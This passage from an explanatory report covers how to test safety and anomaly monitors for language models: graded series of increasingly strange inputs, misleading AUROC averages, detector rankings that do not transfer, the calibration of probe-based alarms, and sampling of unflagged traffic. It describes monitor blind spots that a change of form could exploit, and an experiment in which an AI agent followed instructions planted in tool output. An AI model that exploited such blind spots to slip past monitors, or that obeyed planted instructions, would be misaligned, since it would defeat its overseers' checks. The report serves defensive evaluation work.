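3. Write down which end of the score counts as strange, and set the threshold on ordinary inputs that play no other part in the test.
4. For each step, or grade, report the average raw score, the AUROC against unaltered inputs and the share of inputs flagged.

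The test starts from ordinary inputs, so it can show the anomaly score rising and then falling, which Serrà and colleagues could not show with pooled static.

The table gives invented results for three grades. Scores for ordinary inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and scores for altered inputs have the same standard deviation. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of ordinary inputs.

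| Grade | Average score | AUROC | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1.19 | 0.80 | 13% |
| Strong | 2.33 | 0.95 | 50% |
| Extreme | −1.81 | 0.10 | 0.002% |

The three AUROCs average 0.62, which suggests a weak detector. A detector with an AUROC of 0.62 at every grade would have the same average but flag about 3% of the inputs at each grade, including the extreme one. The detector in the table is useful until inputs become too strange, and then it is worse than having none. Only the separate rows show this change. The middle row also shows that a detector can have an AUROC of 0.95 and still leave half of the inputs unflagged.

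The grades need to be close together. When Osada and colleagues tested averaged static, iResNet failed at only one block width, which a coarser series could have skipped. Each grade also needs enough inputs. If a monitor flags none of 100 inputs, its true flag rate could still be as high as 3%. With 100 altered inputs and 1,000 ordinary ones, the AUROC of a useless score varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.03, so a small dip between two grades may be due to chance.

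### Simple synthetic inputs first

Developers can check for some basic failures quickly. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) test image detectors on a set of synthetic "OOD unit-tests", named after the software tests that each check one small part of a program. They report that surprisingly many detectors struggle with them. The all-black and single-colour images that the Mahalanobis distance often fails to flag are inputs of this type.

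Synthetic images such as plain grey squares also don't need to be checked for familiar objects, as natural images do. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that in some popular test sets for ImageNet detectors, more than half of the supposedly strange images contain an object from one of ImageNet's own classes. If half of the "strange" images are really ordinary, even a perfect detector will do no better than chance on that half. It will rank the other half correctly, so its AUROC will be 0.75.

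Failing a unit test is much more informative than passing one, because a detector that scores a blank image as ordinary is clearly faulty. Passing is weak evidence that the detector works, especially if the developer has trained it on similar inputs, as Hein and colleagues did with noise.

Similar tests are possible for text. The four series below are a proposal, and none is an established benchmark.

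| Axis | Possible grades |
|---|---|
| Repetition | A phrase takes up 5%, 25%, 50% and then 100% of the message |
| Single symbols | One character replaces 10%, 50% and then all of the message |
| Random tokens | Randomly drawn tokens replace 1%, 10%, 50% and then all of the message |
| Unfamiliar format | The same request as prose, as a form, as a data file and as a line in a server log |

*On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* used repeated endings similar to the repetition series, but to test a quality metric rather than a monitor. Perplexity should fall towards the end of the repetition and single-symbol series, and rise towards the end of the random-token series. There is no comparable prediction for distances between activations, so the test is more useful for them.

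A safety monitor should still flag a harmful request when its form becomes strange, but it doesn't necessarily have to flag a harmless message made of one repeated word. The developer should therefore run each series twice, once with harmless content and once with a harmful request that stays readable at every grade. The last grade of the first three series leaves no room for a request, so the harmful version has to stop earlier. If the share flagged falls along the harmful series, somebody could use that change of form to get past the monitor. If it rises along the harmless series, the monitor will produce false alarms like those on the Swahili conversations.

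### Choosing the sign afterwards

Reversing the score for only the extreme grade in the table above would change its AUROC from 0.10 to 0.90 and raise the average from 0.62 to 0.88. No monitor could achieve that average, because a monitor has to use one direction for all its traffic.

Using the test labels to choose a score's sign can also make a useless score look informative. With 50 ordinary and 50 strange inputs, the AUROC of a random score differs from 0.5 by about 0.05 on average, so an analyst who always reports the better direction would get an average AUROC of about 0.55.

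In *Testing the Test*, Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) measured how often the better direction changes. They used image datasets with ten classes, including Imagenette, a selection from ImageNet. They fitted detectors to nine classes and treated the tenth as the anomaly, repeating this with each class in turn. They tested three standard detectors, including distance to the nearest neighbours, on both raw pixels and the codes of a VAE.

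| Images and representation | Class leakage | AUROC below 0.5 | Direction instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, pixels | 0.24 | 3% | 0.10 |
| FashionMNIST, codes | 0.23 | 23% | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10, pixels | 0.76 | 43% | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10, codes | 0.79 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Imagenette, pixels | 0.78 | 43% | 0.63 |
| Imagenette, codes | 0.84 | 50% | 0.63 |

Direction instability is the share of held-out classes that don't fit the more common direction, counting any class with an AUROC within 0.05 of chance as having no direction. For CIFAR-10 it is one half, so reversing the score would improve detection of some classes and worsen it for others. Class leakage is the share of an image's nearest neighbours that belong to a different class. It would be about 0.9 for ten equally common classes that were completely mixed, and CIFAR-10 classes are close to that in both representations. A held-out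 class therefore lies among the ordinary images, and its position among them determines whether it scores high or low.

Ascárate and colleagues propose measuring leakage before trusting this kind of benchmark. Leakage separates clothing from the two photograph datasets, but it doesn't fully explain reversal, because the two representations of clothing have almost the same leakage and very different rates of reversal. Six rows are also few for a claim that leakage predicts reversal.

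These reversals aren't examples of a score falling as inputs become stranger, since leaving out cats doesn't make a photograph of a cat stranger than one of a dog. But a monitor's developer has the same problem as someone who must decide whether high or low scores indicate an anomaly before learning which class is missing. A few labelled examples of one anomaly can't establish whether the next will score high or low.

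### Detector rankings that do not transfer

Picking the detector that did best on a published benchmark does not replace this work, because that detector may still fail on new data. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, tested whether benchmark rankings carry over. They compared seven detectors built on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using seventeen datasets as the ordinary data. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images, every detector missed 89% or more of the strange images for at least one dataset.

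The table gives the share of strange images missed by four of the detectors. The paper calls this a false positive rate because it counts ordinary images as the positives. The largest logit measures how well an image matches its best class name. MCM measures how much better that match is than the image's matches with the other class names, and NegLabel also compares the image with thousands of unrelated words.

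| Ordinary data | NegLabel | MCM | Largest logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 46.2% | 60.0% | 72.7% | 96.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.1% | 19.4% | 14.5% | 18.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 88.7% | 82.4% | 61.5% | 37.7% |
| MNIST | 69.0% | 30.8% | 23.5% | 0.2% |

The ranking of the four methods on handwritten digits is the exact reverse of their ranking on ImageNet. Someone who chose by the ImageNet results would pick NegLabel, the worst of the four on digits, and reject the Mahalanobis distance, which is almost perfect on digits.

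The results differ because the detectors use different evidence. MCM's score doesn't depend on how well an image matches the class names overall, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the score unchanged. The largest logit does change with the overall match. On a dataset of bird species, where the overall match separates ordinary from strange images almost perfectly, MCM missed 23% of the strange images and the largest logit missed 2%. NegLabel depends on whether its list of unrelated words covers the strange images. On the other datasets, about 90% of the words in this list were the same as for ImageNet.

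The best detector can also change when only the underlying model changes. In a comparison of five detectors across three image–text models, this happened on seven of thirteen sets of ordinary data.

De la Jara and colleagues reduce the dependence on the choice of detector by assessing the detector's score, the level of the match and its sharpness separately. They convert each into a percentile among ordinary images and judge an image by its most anomalous percentile. This resembles setting a threshold for each measure and flagging any image that crosses at least one. The method lowered MCM's average miss rate over five tasks from 42.6% to 30.5%, and shrank the gap between the best and worst of five detectors from 29.9 points to 3.3. It did harm in four of 65 cases, when one noisy percentile outweighed an otherwise good detector.

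All of this evidence comes from images, but the same changes affect language-model monitors. Activations change when a developer replaces the monitored model, and ordinary traffic changes when the service opens to new customers. Either change is a reason to repeat the graded tests.

### Before a score may trigger an alarm

A score that ranks inputs well may still work poorly as an alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) examines this problem for probes trained on a language model's activations. In one experiment, an AI agent worked on tasks in which a tool's output contained planted instructions, and the probe predicted whether the agent would follow them. The agent attempted each case ten times. Over single attempts, one version of the probe had an AUROC of 0.922. But at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the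 agent followed the instructions at least once.

Part of the gap arises because the AUROC compares single attempts, whereas false alarms are counted per case. A false alarm on any safe attempt counts against the whole case, so the threshold has to exceed the highest of up to ten safe scores. With ten safe attempts, a 5% false alarm rate per attempt would become about 40% per case if the attempts were independent. Gao also set a minimum of 40 positive cases in advance and labels the result as insufficiently supported. Still, detecting none of 38 cases would be unlikely if the true detection rate were above about 8%.

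Gao asks developers to fix eight things before they treat a score as an alarm:

- what the alarm is meant to detect;
- what information a competing monitor without access to activations may use;
- which inputs count as the same case, so that none appears in both calibration and test;
- when the monitor reads the score, relative to the action it might prevent;
- whether an alarm counts per message, per attempt or per task;
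- which baseline the score has to beat;
- which independent data and which rule set the threshold;
- what the monitor costs in computing, review and wrongly blocked work.

The threshold must also be based on enough data. Suppose a developer sets it at the highest score among m independent safe cases. The false alarm rate exceeds 5% only if all m cases scored below the top 5% of the distribution, which has a probability of 0.95^m. This probability drops below 5% at m = 59, so the developer needs at least 59 cases for 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is no more than 5%. At the same confidence, a 1% limit requires 299 cases. Another of the experiments had only 23 safe cases, so the rule set no threshold, and the monitor had no false alarms only because it could never raise an alarm.

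Even with enough calibration data, a threshold may not hold later. In the experiment with planted instructions, two monitors with thresholds meant for 10% false alarms had false alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases. A monitor with a higher AUROC can also catch fewer cases at a given false alarm limit. When a probe for predicting refusals was retrained to do well at low false alarm rates, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its detection rate at the 10% limit rose from 77.8% to 81.1%. None of the four settings met the full standard for an alarm.

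The standard doesn't include a graded series, though. An anomaly score could satisfy all eight conditions on the collected cases and still fail to flag the strangest inputs, so the graded test is an additional requirement.

### Reading what the monitor passed

After deployment, the misses are in the traffic that a staged system like that of Cunningham and colleagues never passes on for review. The direct way to find them is to fully review a random sample of unflagged conversations.

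Suppose a monitor missed 50 harmful conversations in a month, and reviewers read a random 5% of the unflagged traffic. If they recognise every harmful conversation they read, the probability that they find at least one is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%. With 10 missed conversations a month, the probability is 40% after one month and 79% after three. If reviewers recognise only 60% of the harmful conversations they read, the probability of finding at least one of the 50 falls from 92% to 78%.

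A 5% sample that contains no missed conversations may still leave dozens undetected, because even with 58 missed conversations in total, the chance that the sample contains none is at least 5%. Any missed conversations the sample does contain give the developer examples to study and a way to estimate the total, since each one represents about 20. The estimate is rough when only a few are found.

OpenAI says its evaluations of its monitoring system include audits of current internal traffic, red-teaming, and tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. The audits can find behaviour that nobody thought to simulate.

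Reading 5% of a million conversations means reading 50,000, but a developer who suspects a falling score can read fewer by concentrating on the lowest scores. Suppose the developer has time to read 5,000 conversations and the monitor has missed ten harmful ones. A uniform sample would have a 5% chance of including at least one of the ten. If all ten are among the 10,000 conversations with the lowest anomaly scores, a random half of those 10,000 would have a 99.9% chance. But some scores fall only into the ordinary range, as can happen with an automated transcript that contains a few odd tokens. A search of the lowest scores would miss these conversations, so part of the sample should still be drawn uniformly from the full million.

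Tracking the distribution of scores takes almost no extra work. If 0.1% of ordinary conversations score below some low value, a million conversations should include about 1,000 such scores. A count of 1,500 would be far outside chance variation and would mean that the traffic contains something new, even if no single conversation reached the alarm threshold. The count wouldn't show whether the new traffic was harmful, and a handful of dangerous conversations would be too few to change it noticeably.

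The developer should use what the reviewers find to add new tests. For instance, if a missed conversation was mostly tool output, the developer can build a series of test conversations with increasing amounts of tool output and see where the score begins to fall.

### Axes that nobody graded

A graded test gives evidence only about its own axis. Covering ten axes at five grades each takes 50 tests, but inputs can be strange along several axes at once, and the grades form nearly ten million combinations. Passing all 50 tests is little evidence that a score will work on a long, repetitive message in an unfamiliar language and format. No single score could pass every possible test, because of the blind spots that Jaziri and colleagues proved to exist.

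The main advantage of random review over tests made in advance is that nobody has to name the axis first. But the reviewer must be able to recognise the harm, and the harm must happen often enough to be sampled. If a failure occurs in only one conversation, a 5% sample has a 95% chance of missing it.
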